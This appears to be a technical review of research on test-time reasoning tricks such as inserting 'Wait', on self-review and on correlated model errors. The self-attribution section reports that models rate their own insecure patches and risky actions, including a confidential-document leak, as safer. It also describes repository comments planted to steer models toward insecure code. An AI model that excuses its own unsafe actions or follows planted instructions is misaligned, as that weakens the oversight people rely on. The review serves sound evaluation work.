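Muennighoff and colleagues introduced budget forcing in January 2025, together with the reasoning model s1-32B. They fine-tuned this model from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from one of Google's models. In budget forcing, each time the model generates the marker that ends its reasoning, the software replaces the marker with "Wait", up to a set number of times. After that, the model ends its reasoning normally and answers. If it reaches the token limit first, the software adds the end marker, and the model answers from its reasoning so far.

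*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) later restated the method and says the purpose of "Wait" is to encourage "more exploration", which is broader than rechecking a particular step.

On AIME 2024, the accuracy of s1-32B rose from 50% without insertions to 53% with two insertions. It reached 57% with more, and had levelled off by six insertions. The test has only 30 problems, so the whole gain is two more correct answers.

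Muennighoff and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the amount of reasoning and found a clear upward trend. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, showed that most of this trend comes from the other half of budget forcing, which cuts reasoning off. Wu tested s1 with limits from 500 to 8,000 tokens and three other models with similar limits. All four became more accurate as the limit rose, including two with no training on long reasoning. A short limit makes a model answer before it has finished reasoning, so raising the limit helps. The curve is therefore little evidence of what "Wait" does, because "Wait" is inserted only after the model has finished reasoning on its own.

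### What happens after the second "Wait"

Wu also examined the published s1 outputs on AIME 2024 for up to seven insertions. Accuracy was fairly steady over the first three, rose at the fourth and fell at the fifth. Even while accuracy was steady, some of the solved problems changed. With a second "Wait", the model solved a problem it had missed with one, but missed another it had solved.

Wu then tested four models with two insertions each, at temperature 0.7. The "unchanged" columns give the share of answers that matched the model's previous answer.

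| Model | Accuracy at first | After one "Wait" | After two | Unchanged after one | Unchanged after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% | 14.4% | 15.6% | 85.6% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% | 16.7% | 18.9% | 70.0% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

The last model is the only one here that behaves like a typical reasoning model, and it gained nothing. Over three runs of 30 problems, it started with 20 wrong answers out of 90. After the first "Wait" it changed one answer. Since accuracy stayed the same, that answer must have been wrong both before and after, so the repair rate was zero. The other models also gained very little. Qwen2.5-72B's gain of 3.3 points is three answers out of 90.

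Wu's procedure differs slightly from the one used for s1. Wu added "Wait" after the model's finished response and sent the whole conversation back. Models seem to revise less readily once they have stated an answer, so the result may understate the effect of inserting "Wait" inside the reasoning.

One of Wu's examples shows why more insertions don't reliably help. A model first answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. After one "Wait" it compared the decimals correctly and fixed its answer, but after another it returned to the wrong one. An operator who doesn't know the answer can't tell which reply to keep. Wu tried to break the repetition by raising the temperature to about 2, but this sharply reduced the accuracy of most models. The distilled reasoning model tolerated the higher temperature but still left 96.7% of its answers unchanged.

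In *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul retested budget forcing across model families, in non-reasoning models and with other keywords, and found that it helps in some cases but not in others.

### A learned replacement for "Wait"

If the trouble is that "Wait" is a poor choice of word, a better one might work. Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025), in *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, used training to find a replacement. They added a new token to three small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 by fine-tuning them on R1's reasoning. They trained only the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. They started with the embedding of "Wait" and used reinforcement learning on 40,000 mathematics problems to adjust it so that the models would produce correct answers in the required format.

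The table gives accuracy with up to three insertions and a limit of 9,216 tokens. MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, harder than GSM8K and easier than AIME.

| Model and test | No insertion | "Wait" | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.1% | 80.1% | 83.7% |
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH500 | 79.9% | 81.2% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 23.9% | 23.9% | 24.1% |
| Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 88.8% | 91.7% | 94.9% |
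| Qwen 7B, MATH500 | 89.4% | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| Qwen 7B, AIME 2024 | 46.1% | 47.2% | 46.8% |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 78.4% | 84.9% | 93.8% |
| Llama 8B, MATH500 | 79.6% | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 8B, AIME 2024 | 35.7% | 38.4% | 41.3% |

This is the best evidence that inserting "Wait" can still help a reasoning model. The insertion raised accuracy by 1.3 to 6.5 points on GSM8K and MATH500, and by about 2 to 3 points on multiple-choice reasoning tasks outside mathematics. On AIME 2024 only the Llama model clearly improved, and on AIME 2025 no model gained a full point.

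The learned token usually did better where "Wait" already worked and added little elsewhere. Ringel and colleagues therefore suggest trying "Wait" first, because if it fails, training a token probably won't be worthwhile. Training took about five days per model on eight data-center GPUs and requires access to the model's weights.

In their comparison of fixed phrases, the gain varied with the phrase. On GSM8K, "Wait" raised the 7B model's accuracy by 2.9 points and "Hmm" by 2.4, but "Alternatively" raised it by only 0.5. The explicit instruction "Critique your previous step and try again" added 0.1 points for the 7B model and lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy by 2 points. All of these phrases keep the model reasoning, so continuation alone doesn't explain the gain, although the continuations may differ in length.

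Ringel and colleagues also report that, on GSM8K, the 1.5B model was right with the learned token and wrong without any insertion in 7% of cases, and the reverse in 2%. Given the model's starting accuracy, those shares correspond to a repair rate of about 32% and a damage rate of about 3%. Some of the changes in both directions are probably due to chance, because they sampled the answers at temperature 0.9.

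### Scoring can reverse the result

Ringel and colleagues first scored replies with a program that searched for the final answer in a LaTeX box and counted a reply as wrong if it found none. By that measure, "Wait" lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy on GSM8K from 66.0% to 62.9%. When a second language model judged the replies that the program couldn't read, "Wait" instead raised accuracy from 78.1% to 80.1%.

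The share of replies with a boxed answer fell from 83% to 77% with "Wait", but rose to 96% with the learned token, whose training had rewarded that format. The learned token's apparent gain was 14.8 points under the strict scoring program and 5.6 points under the more tolerant scoring. Anyone comparing results for budget forcing needs to know how the researchers extracted the answers, because the extraction method can affect the results more than the choice of word.

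### Forcing a model past its own stopping point

An operator could save insertions for cases where the model seems unsure. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Nogueira, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this. The software regularly makes the model produce a provisional answer and takes the lowest probability among that answer's tokens as the model's certainty. For example, if an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.999 and 0.96, the certainty is 0.96. The software adds "Wait" only when the model tries to stop while its certainty is below a threshold such as 0.99.

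Even with this filter, the insertions brought little benefit on AIME 2025. A 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 roughly matched its normal accuracy, and a 70B one could do worse. Nogueira and colleagues attribute the loss to reasoning that drifts when it continues unnecessarily, but they give no figures for this comparison.

Their other measurements suggest why there was so little to gain. The 14B model reached most of its correct answers within about 10,000 tokens of reasoning and very few after 25,000. The 70B model plateaued at about 20,000. Certainty kept rising towards 1 after accuracy flattened, so later reasoning mostly raised the models' certainty in answers they already had, including the wrong ones.

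### When training has shortened the reasoning

A model that stops too early looks like a better candidate for "Wait". In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) accidentally created one through a common training practice. They gave Qwen3.5-4B additional reinforcement learning with every attempt capped at about 4,000 tokens. The model got much better at answering within that limit, but it no longer improved when the limit was raised. With 64,000 tokens available, it averaged about 5,000 on AIME problems, while the original model averaged 27,000 and was far more accurate.

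The researchers then tried to recover the lost reasoning. They removed the end marker and the final answer, added "Wait" and let the model continue, up to four times. The table gives the results in percentage points. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Test | Trained model against the original, 64k limit | Effect of "Wait" on the trained model, 64k limit | Effect of "Wait" on the trained model, 4k limit |
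|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | −30.2 | 0.0 | −36.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | −9.1 | +2.7 | −51.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | −9.0 | +5.0 | −5.1 |

The insertions recovered none of the loss on AIME, about a third on GPQA-Diamond and just over half on LiveCodeBench. They added only about 2,600 to 2,700 tokens, so the reasoning on AIME was still less than a third of its original length. Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that training had compressed the reasoning itself, not just taught the model to stop early. These results come from a specially trained checkpoint, so they don't show how the standard Qwen3.5-4B responds to "Wait".

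The losses at the 4,000-token limit probably occur because the procedure deletes an answer the model has already produced, and the extra reasoning then uses up the remaining tokens before the model can answer again. An operator can avoid this by keeping the earlier answer as a fallback or reserving tokens for a new one.

When the token limit was tight, forcing an answer helped much more than forcing more reasoning. The original Qwen3.5-4B hit the 4,000-token limit on 96% of GPQA-Diamond questions. When the software ended the model's reasoning there and forced an answer, accuracy rose by 56.2 points.

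### Banning the word

Wang and colleagues suppressed "wait" instead of inserting it, using a method they call NoWait. They listed 17 words that often accompany reflection and gave the corresponding tokens such low scores that the model almost never picks them. The list includes "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", but also "but", "check", "verify", "now" and "any".

The table shows accuracy before and after the ban for three reasoning models that Wang and colleagues classify as trained with reinforcement learning. AMC 2023 is an easier mathematics competition than AIME.

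| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 13–16% |

The models wrote considerably less and were about as accurate. The largest AIME difference is about five answers out of 150, so none of the AIME differences is big enough to interpret. Any gain may come partly from more replies finishing within the token limit, because Wang and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if it reached 32,768 tokens without completing its reasoning.

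The ban did more harm to other models. Two models that reason about images lost accuracy on all four image benchmarks, by up to 7.3 points. The smaller Qwen3 models, which learned to reason by distillation, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues think the distilled models depend more on the form of the reasoning they copied, so removing its usual turning points disrupts the rest.

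### What removal shows about insertion

Banning "wait", as NoWait does, and inserting it act at different points in a solution, so NoWait's results don't refute the case for insertion. Suppose a reasoning model writes "wait" 20 times in a solution, and two of those lead to a correction. A ban removes all 20, though the model may begin the two useful corrections with other words. An insertion adds a 21st when the model was about to stop, which helps only if the answer at that point is wrong and the model can fix it. A ban doesn't test that, and its results are even less informative about an ordinary model, which may write no "wait" to begin with.

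Wang and colleagues' list of banned words is also too broad to isolate the effect of "wait". Blocking "check" and "but" interferes with ordinary explanation as well as with reflection, and researchers would need to ban each word separately to tell which ones matter. NoWait does show that reinforcement-trained models can drop many of their explicit pauses on mathematics problems without becoming noticeably less accurate. That weakens the assumption behind budget forcing that an additional pause is likely to be productive.

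### Confirming the first answer

These results fit the view that reasoning models often reach an answer early and spend much of the remaining text confirming it. Wu found that s1 could still give correct answers when only a third of its original output remained. In one example from Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-32B derived essentially the same algebra five times. With the reflection words banned, it still discarded a false root and checked its solution against both original equations, but did each only once.

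A model should confirm its correct answers, so one that is correct 78% of the time should confirm at least 78% of its answers. The distilled model in Wu's test failed by also keeping almost all of the 22% that were wrong. An inserted "Wait" then leads the model to reread its own solution, find nothing wrong, and confirm the answer again.

### Which models and tasks still gain

The clearest gains are still in ordinary models and in hybrid models with reasoning mode off. Among reasoning models, the best results come from small distilled ones on school-level and moderately difficult mathematics, where Ringel and colleagues found improvements of up to 6.5 points. Zavidnyi and colleagues' programming result is promising, but it comes from one unusual checkpoint.

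On competition problems, repeated insertion has mostly produced no gain, or only one or two more correct answers. A model may reach the token limit before it tries to stop, so the software never inserts "Wait". When the model does stop with a wrong answer, the cause may be a failed approach that rechecking the same solution won't reveal. On easy problems, a strong reasoning model leaves few mistakes to correct.

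Nearly all of this evidence comes from distilled or small models. Large models trained mainly by reinforcement learning were harmed least by the ban on "wait", and there is hardly any published evidence on whether inserting the word helps them.

### What the visible word says about checking

A "Wait" in a reasoning trace is weak evidence that the model checked anything. In Wu's tests, models often followed it with a phrase such as "Let's re-check this" and then repeated the earlier solution. DeepSeek-V3 gave identical responses after the first and second "Wait" in 86.7% of cases, and the distilled reasoning model did so in 55.6%. These figures include only exact copies, not repetitions with slightly different wording.

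The absence of the word is equally uninformative, since Qwen3-32B still made checks under the ban. Better evidence of a check is new work in the trace after the pause, such as substituting the result into the original equation or reaching it by another method. Even a changed answer doesn't prove that a check took place. When Wu's model went back to claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, it first wrote that it would go through the comparison step by step.

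## A pause compared with a review in a fresh context

When a model has drafted a patch, a command or an email, the operator often needs to have the draft judged rather than revised. The simplest way is to ask the same model in the same conversation, perhaps inserting "Wait" before its verdict as a safeguard. The alternative is to have the draft reviewed in a fresh context, without the conversation that produced it.

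A model asked to review its work in the same conversation may show self-attribution bias, a tendency to judge an action more kindly when the conversation presents it as the model's own. Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured this in ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. They had the models rate the same work under three conditions. In the same-turn condition, the user asks for a patch and a rating of it in one message, and the model's reply contains both. In the turn-boundary condition, the patch is in the model's earlier turn, and a new user message asks for the rating. In the fresh context, the baseline, the user presents "a proposed code patch" without naming an author.

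### Telling working code from broken code

For the code-correctness task, the models wrote patches for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problem reports from open-source Python projects. Khullar and colleagues chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common. They ran the benchmark's tests on every patch so that they could compare the ratings with the test results.

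Their measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(r_pass > r_fail) + ½ × P(r_pass = r_fail)

A model that rates at random scores 0.5, and one that always ranks working patches above failing ones scores 1.

The AUROC was 0.99 in the fresh context, 0.92 after a turn boundary and 0.89 in the same turn. Out of 100 pairs of one working and one failing patch, the model would rank the failing patch higher in about 1 pair in the fresh context, 8 after a turn boundary and 11 in the same turn. Moving the question from the same turn to a new message closes only 0.03 of the 0.10 gap with the fresh context, and a difference that small could be partly chance.

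AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so adding two points to every rating wouldn't change it. Here the order changed because the model inflated its ratings of wrong code more than its ratings of correct code. This may be partly a ceiling effect, since a patch already rated 9 out of 10 can gain only one point. The cause makes little difference to the operator, because the rating is supposed to catch the failing patches.

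### What the 0.99 refers to

The paper's descriptions of the 0.99 score seem to conflict. The main text gives it as the score of a model rating its own patches at baseline. But the caption of the figure that plots these ratings describes Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's code, and the researchers' post about the study gives 0.99 as the same-turn score for code that the rating model did not write.

The fall from 0.99 to 0.89 is the effect of moving a model's own patch from a fresh context into the turn where the model wrote it. The main text labels the 0.99 baseline as the model's rating of its own work. If the baseline had come from Claude rating GPT-5's code, the fall would also reflect a change of judge. A later passage lists 0.99 separately for another model's code, both in the same turn and after a turn boundary, but these are different measurements that gave the same number.

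In the caption, GPT-5 rates its own code, but in the later passage the judge is Claude Sonnet 4. The 0.89 and 0.92 seem to describe a single model, but it isn't clear which.

### Insecure code and risky actions

In the code-risk task, Khullar and colleagues hid instructions in the repository as comments from a maintainer. The instructions steered the model towards unsafe code, such as a database query open to injection. The researchers kept only the patches that followed them, so every patch was insecure. The models rated these patches as less risky and recommended merging them more often when the conversation presented the code as their own. Approvals rose more after a turn boundary than within the same turn.

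In the computer-use tasks, models rated the risk of an action such as clicking a link in an email. An earlier draft of *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025) gives averages for 65 high-risk scenarios. The models rated the risk at 82 out of 100 before the action, and at 61 after a turn in which they had supposedly taken it. The researchers had written these actions into the model's turn, so the rating can drop even when the model didn't choose the action.

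The draft also compares the two positions within a conversation. For the ethics tasks, the table gives the share of cases in which the model judged its own work more favorably than at baseline, then the share in which its judgment was less favorable.

| Task | Same turn | After a turn boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use, average change in risk rating | −15.6 points | −20.4 points |
| Essays on ethical dilemmas | 48.4% / 26.6% | 57.3% / 14.6% |
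| Multiple-choice ethics questions | 70.4% / 21.9% | 48.0% / 40.8% |

The turn boundary reduced the bias on multiple-choice questions and increased it on the other two tasks. (According to the draft's text, the same-turn effect is strongest for computer use, but its figures show the opposite.) An operator therefore can't count on a new message to make the rating less biased.

Some individual ratings also differed far more than the averages. In a simulation where the model could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in the fresh context and at 0 when the leak was its own action. Such reversals were uncommon, but they were five to ten times more common than reversals in the other direction.

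### Position matters more than a stated author

Khullar and colleagues also kept insecure patches in the fresh context and changed only how the prompt identified their author. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named that model as the author, named another model, or named no author. Placing the patch in the model's own turn changed the ratings much more.

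The bias was strongest when the model had just produced the work itself. It was often weak or absent when the researchers put another model's patch in the same position. A developer who tested a self-review step on a fixed collection of another model's patches would therefore measure an AUROC of 0.99 but get 0.89 in use. Tsui's benchmark also uses planted errors that the tested model didn't write. If correcting works like rating in this respect, a model may have more trouble correcting its own errors than the benchmark suggests.

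Two other studies found that models treat an answer differently depending on who they are told wrote it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025), Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice from a fictitious second model, and then gave a final answer. The model changed its first answer in 32.5% of cases when the researchers hid that answer and in 13.1% when they left it visible. It never changed a visible answer when the advice contained no information. But when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from another model, seeing the answer no longer made a change less likely, with rates of 31.3% for hidden answers and 33.2% for visible ones.

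In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, score sets of story ideas. Each set was 20 sentences selected from a fixed pool of 200, so the writing style couldn't reveal which model had selected them. The models gave their own selections an average of 4.92 out of 7 under the label "your own selection" and 4.50 under the label "another language model". Other models' selections averaged 4.91 and 4.48 under the same labels. The label shifted the score by about 0.4 points, while the model that had actually made the selection made almost no difference.

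The disagreement with Khullar and colleagues is smaller than it looks. A shift of 0.4 points is about 7% of the range from 1 to 7, and the half-point differences they treat as minor are 5% of their range. Story ideas also have no correct score, so a label can influence the judgment more easily. For an operator, the sensible precaution is to move the work to a fresh context and not mention in the prompt who wrote it.

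### A pause before the rating

Khullar and colleagues did not test the word "Wait" or any other inserted pause, so their study doesn't show whether one would reduce the bias. Their closest experiment varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated insecure code. This had no consistent effect, though the bias weakened with longer reasoning in some cases. The researchers suggest that the added text makes the situation less like one where the model has just produced the work.

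There are also reasons to doubt that "Wait" would help here. The word barely moves a model's internal state along the conversational-role direction, so it probably doesn't make the work look like somebody else's. And if the model lowered every rating by the same amount after "Wait", the AUROC would stay the same. An operator with an open-weight model could test this by adding "Wait" or "Next" just before the rating and comparing both with a review in a fresh context, using work that the model has just written and that tests can score.

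Published tests of a pause before self-rating are hard to find. The nearest is the experiment in Song Tae-Eun's *Cross-Context Review*, where a second review in the same conversation serves as the pause and the model looks for errors instead of giving a rating. Song argues that a new session doesn't give the model a rest, because nothing happens in a model between sessions. A new session changes only what the model reads.

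Song had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. In the table, precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the model found. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
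| One review in the same conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh context, work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same conversation | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The review in a fresh context was significantly better than a second review in the same conversation (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than a single review there (p = 0.26). *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) summarises a related experiment in which a second round of review increased false positives by 62%.

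Song's experiment is weak evidence in either direction. The reviews within the conversation were in Korean and the fresh ones were in English, which could explain most of the fresh reviews' advantage. However, the program that matched findings to errors compared them with Korean descriptions, which may have put the English reviews at a disadvantage. Song also excluded one run of the single same-conversation review after finding that 92% of its reported problems appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. With that run included, the fresh review would have been significantly better than all three alternatives.

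The result doesn't contradict the AUROC figures, because Song's models had to search for planted errors, while Khullar and colleagues' models had to rate work they had just written. In practice, though, a fresh review can leave out context the reviewer needs. Song's fresh reviewer saw the work without the request behind it, so it couldn't check whether the work did what the user had asked. In the code-correctness task, the fresh reviewer saw both the problem report and the patch.

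### Preference for familiar text

Moving work to a fresh context removes the cue that the model wrote it, but the model might still favor text that resembles its own. Researchers call this self-preference, and the evidence for it has weakened as measurements have improved.

A good model's preference for its own answers doesn't prove bias, because those answers may be better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that a model that always prefers its own answers to a much weaker model's may be right every time. A judge can also give unreliable verdicts on questions it can't answer itself, whoever wrote the responses. When the study compared how judges vote on their own responses and on another model's for such questions, only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant.

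Chae and colleagues also had their judges score the story selections without labels. Seven of the ten rated their own selections higher on average than the others'. Kimi K2.6 gave its own an average of 4.88 and the others 3.79, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. The judges' average preference for their own selections was 0.003 points after adjusting for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. That figure excludes two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores for every criterion.

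Other work still finds self-preference when the judges can see real text. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges checked answers against lists of criteria. To test whether familiarity explains the preference, the study grouped texts by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict the text. Among the most predictable texts, the self-preference ratio, where 1 means no preference, was still 1.48 on programming problems but only 1.03 on health questions. On the programming problems, it rose to 1.88 for answers that the judge recognised as its own.

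These findings are consistent if judges recognise their own style, since the story selections had no such style to recognise. But a judge may also miss an error in its own answer because it lacks the knowledge to spot it, which would look like self-preference even if the judge didn't favour its own text. In Guey and Bougault (2026), *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, four models revised text to meet instructions that a program can check, and the bias was weak or absent. Clear criteria probably reduce the bias.

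### Mistakes that models share

A more serious limit on a fresh review is that the reviewing model may also be unable to produce the right answer. The models Tsui tested corrected only about 4% to 11% of their own errors, even when a user presented those errors to them. Using a different model as the reviewer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would have agreed 33% of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs agreed 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% at random.

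Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. An operator who picks the strongest available reviewer may therefore get the one whose mistakes most resemble those of a strong author model.

Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement between models, since some wrong options attract almost all of them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates the expected agreement for each pair from how often the remaining models choose the same wrong answer to the same question. This better measures whether two models are unusually alike, but for an operator, an error that nearly all models make is just as hard to catch as one that only two related models share.

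Suppose a second model answers each question itself and raises an alarm when it disagrees with the first. The share of the first model's errors that it misses is then:

missed share = P(second wrong | first wrong) × P(same wrong answer | both wrong)

If the second model also fails on half of the questions that the first got wrong, and gives the same wrong answer on 60% of those, it misses 0.5 × 0.60, or 30%, of the first model's errors. If each model instead chose its wrong answers at random from three wrong options, the second would miss about 17%.

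The same mechanism distorts automated grading. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked correct answers wrong whenever it didn't know them.

Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. On questions about Colombian law, models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 scored only 84.3% because the correct models were sometimes outvoted. The best single model scored 90.5%.

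Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasts have the same error variance σ² and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is:

σ² × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] ÷ n

For three models with a correlation of 0.77, this gives 0.85σ², so averaging reduces the variance by only 15%. Averaging would reduce it by 53% for three people with a correlation of 0.2, and by 67% for three independent forecasters.

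### Degrees of independence

A check is more independent when fewer things could cause both the original error and a failure to notice it. The table lists which of these causes each kind of check removes and what can still let an error through.

| Check | What it removes | What can still let an error through |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait" in the same turn | Nothing from what the model reads | The authorship cue, the earlier reasoning and missing knowledge |
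| Same model in a fresh context | The authorship cue and the earlier reasoning | Missing knowledge and a preference for familiar text |
| Different model in a fresh context | The author's own habits and some gaps in its knowledge | Mistakes that many models share |
| Trained verifier | Reliance on a general model's judgment | Errors unlike those in its training data |
| Running the code | Reliance on anyone's opinion of the code | Cases that the tests don't cover |
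| Human review | Reliance on models and on fixed tests | The reviewer's own oversights |

A different reviewing model helps most when it has knowledge the first one lacks. If self-attribution bias is the only concern, a fresh context with the same model may be enough. In a comment on the post about the study, Khullar said models showed little leniency towards their own code at baseline.

A second opinion can also do harm if the first model gives it too much weight. Kumaran and colleagues calculated how much each piece of advice should have changed Gemma's confidence, given the adviser's stated accuracy. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, it reacted to contrary advice 2.58 times as strongly as it should have, but gave supporting advice about the right weight. If a reviewer wrongly flags a correct answer, the first model could therefore abandon it, which is an argument for having something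 other than that model settle disagreements.

Developers train a verifier to score new solutions by using example solutions with correctness labels, such as those in PRM800K. The labels provide information about errors that a prompt can't supply. But a verifier trained on mathematics may be unreliable on contracts, and even in mathematics it can miss kinds of mistakes that the labels rarely covered.

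Running code provides evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgment of the code. One of Song's planted errors was in a Python function for counting business days. Python numbers Saturday as 5 and Sunday as 6, and the function excluded only days numbered 6 or higher, so it counted Saturdays as working days. A reviewer can easily miss this error, but a test that includes a Saturday will fail. But the test has to be based on a correct understanding of the task. If the same model writes the function and the test, and treats Saturday as a business day in both, the test will pass.

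Tests can also pass code that people would reject. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked open-source maintainers to review AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench's automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. The opposite mistake was rare. In a smaller check of 31 patches for 27 issues, METR found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

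A maintainer may refuse to merge a patch that has no bugs because the code is hard to maintain or does more than the issue required. SWE-bench's tests don't check for these problems. The AUROC of 0.99 for a fresh review measures agreement with those tests, so a model could match them almost perfectly and still recommend patches that a maintainer would send back.

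## Choosing and testing a safeguard for a given task

An operator could use the extra tokens that "Wait" requires for a longer first attempt, several attempts with a vote, a second pass on selected answers, or a trained verifier that scores each answer. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on self-correction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found that many researchers had not compared it with strong alternatives.

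### Repeated "Wait" or several attempts

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compared repeatedly inserting "Wait" with taking a vote at the same token budget, using three small reasoning models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. On GSM8K, the smallest model normally reasoned for 385 tokens and got 82.2% of the problems right. Inserting "Wait" initially raised its accuracy to 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens, but further insertions lowered it to 70.3% at about 16,000.

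The researchers then used 16,000 tokens per problem on separate attempts, about 40 at 385 tokens each, and took the most common answer. This raised accuracy by 10.1 points over the model's normal level, whereas repeatedly inserting "Wait" had lowered it by 11.8. For a model like this, one or two insertions may be worth a few hundred tokens, but a large token budget is better used for voting among separate attempts.

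Voting needs answers that a program can match, so it suits numbers and multiple-choice options better than emails or patches. It also doesn't help on every task. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that voting didn't consistently improve accuracy on factual questions, though it did reduce false answers, largely because the models declined to answer more often. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), where the task was to carry out a long series of steps, voting did worse than step-by-step reasoning that used the same number of tokens.

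### A longer first attempt or a second pass

*Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tests whether a second pass is worth the extra computation. Its system, SEVRA, examines a model's first attempt and either accepts the answer or has the same model verify it. The verification prompt tells the model to run at least two checks suited to the answer, such as substituting it back into the problem, and then to keep the answer if it passes or repair it if it fails.

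Dip and colleagues trained a small classifier on 2,000 mathematics problems to predict when verification would turn a wrong answer into a right one, and used its predictions to decide whether to verify. Its inputs are limited to information an operator would have, such as the text of the attempt, its length and whether it finished normally.

Qwen3-4B solved the problems with reasoning on. The table gives accuracy and the average number of tokens per problem, including prompts and any extra call to extract a final answer.

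| Method | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, limit of 4,096 tokens | 59.0% | 4,313 | 93.4% | 1,180 |
| The same, then verify every answer | 75.5% | 8,125 | 93.4% | 2,932 |
| The same, then verify selected answers | 76.3% | 7,104 | 94.5% | 1,335 |
| One attempt, limit of 8,192 tokens | 76.0% | 5,124 | 94.5% | 1,157 |

Verifying only selected answers, instead of all of them, reduced the share of all answers that went from right to wrong from 2.2% to 1.0% on MATH500 and from 1.25% to zero on GSM8K. But doubling the token limit on the first attempt gave about the same accuracy as selective verification, with 28% fewer tokens on MATH500. On GSM8K, the higher limit used slightly fewer tokens than the lower one, because fewer attempts were cut off and needed the extra call.

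Verifying every answer on MATH500 raised accuracy by 16.5 points, but most of that gain came from letting the model finish attempts that the lower limit had cut off. These made up 45.4% of all attempts, and verification raised their accuracy from 11.9% to 48.7%. Accuracy on the finished attempts fell slightly, from 98.2% to 97.8%.

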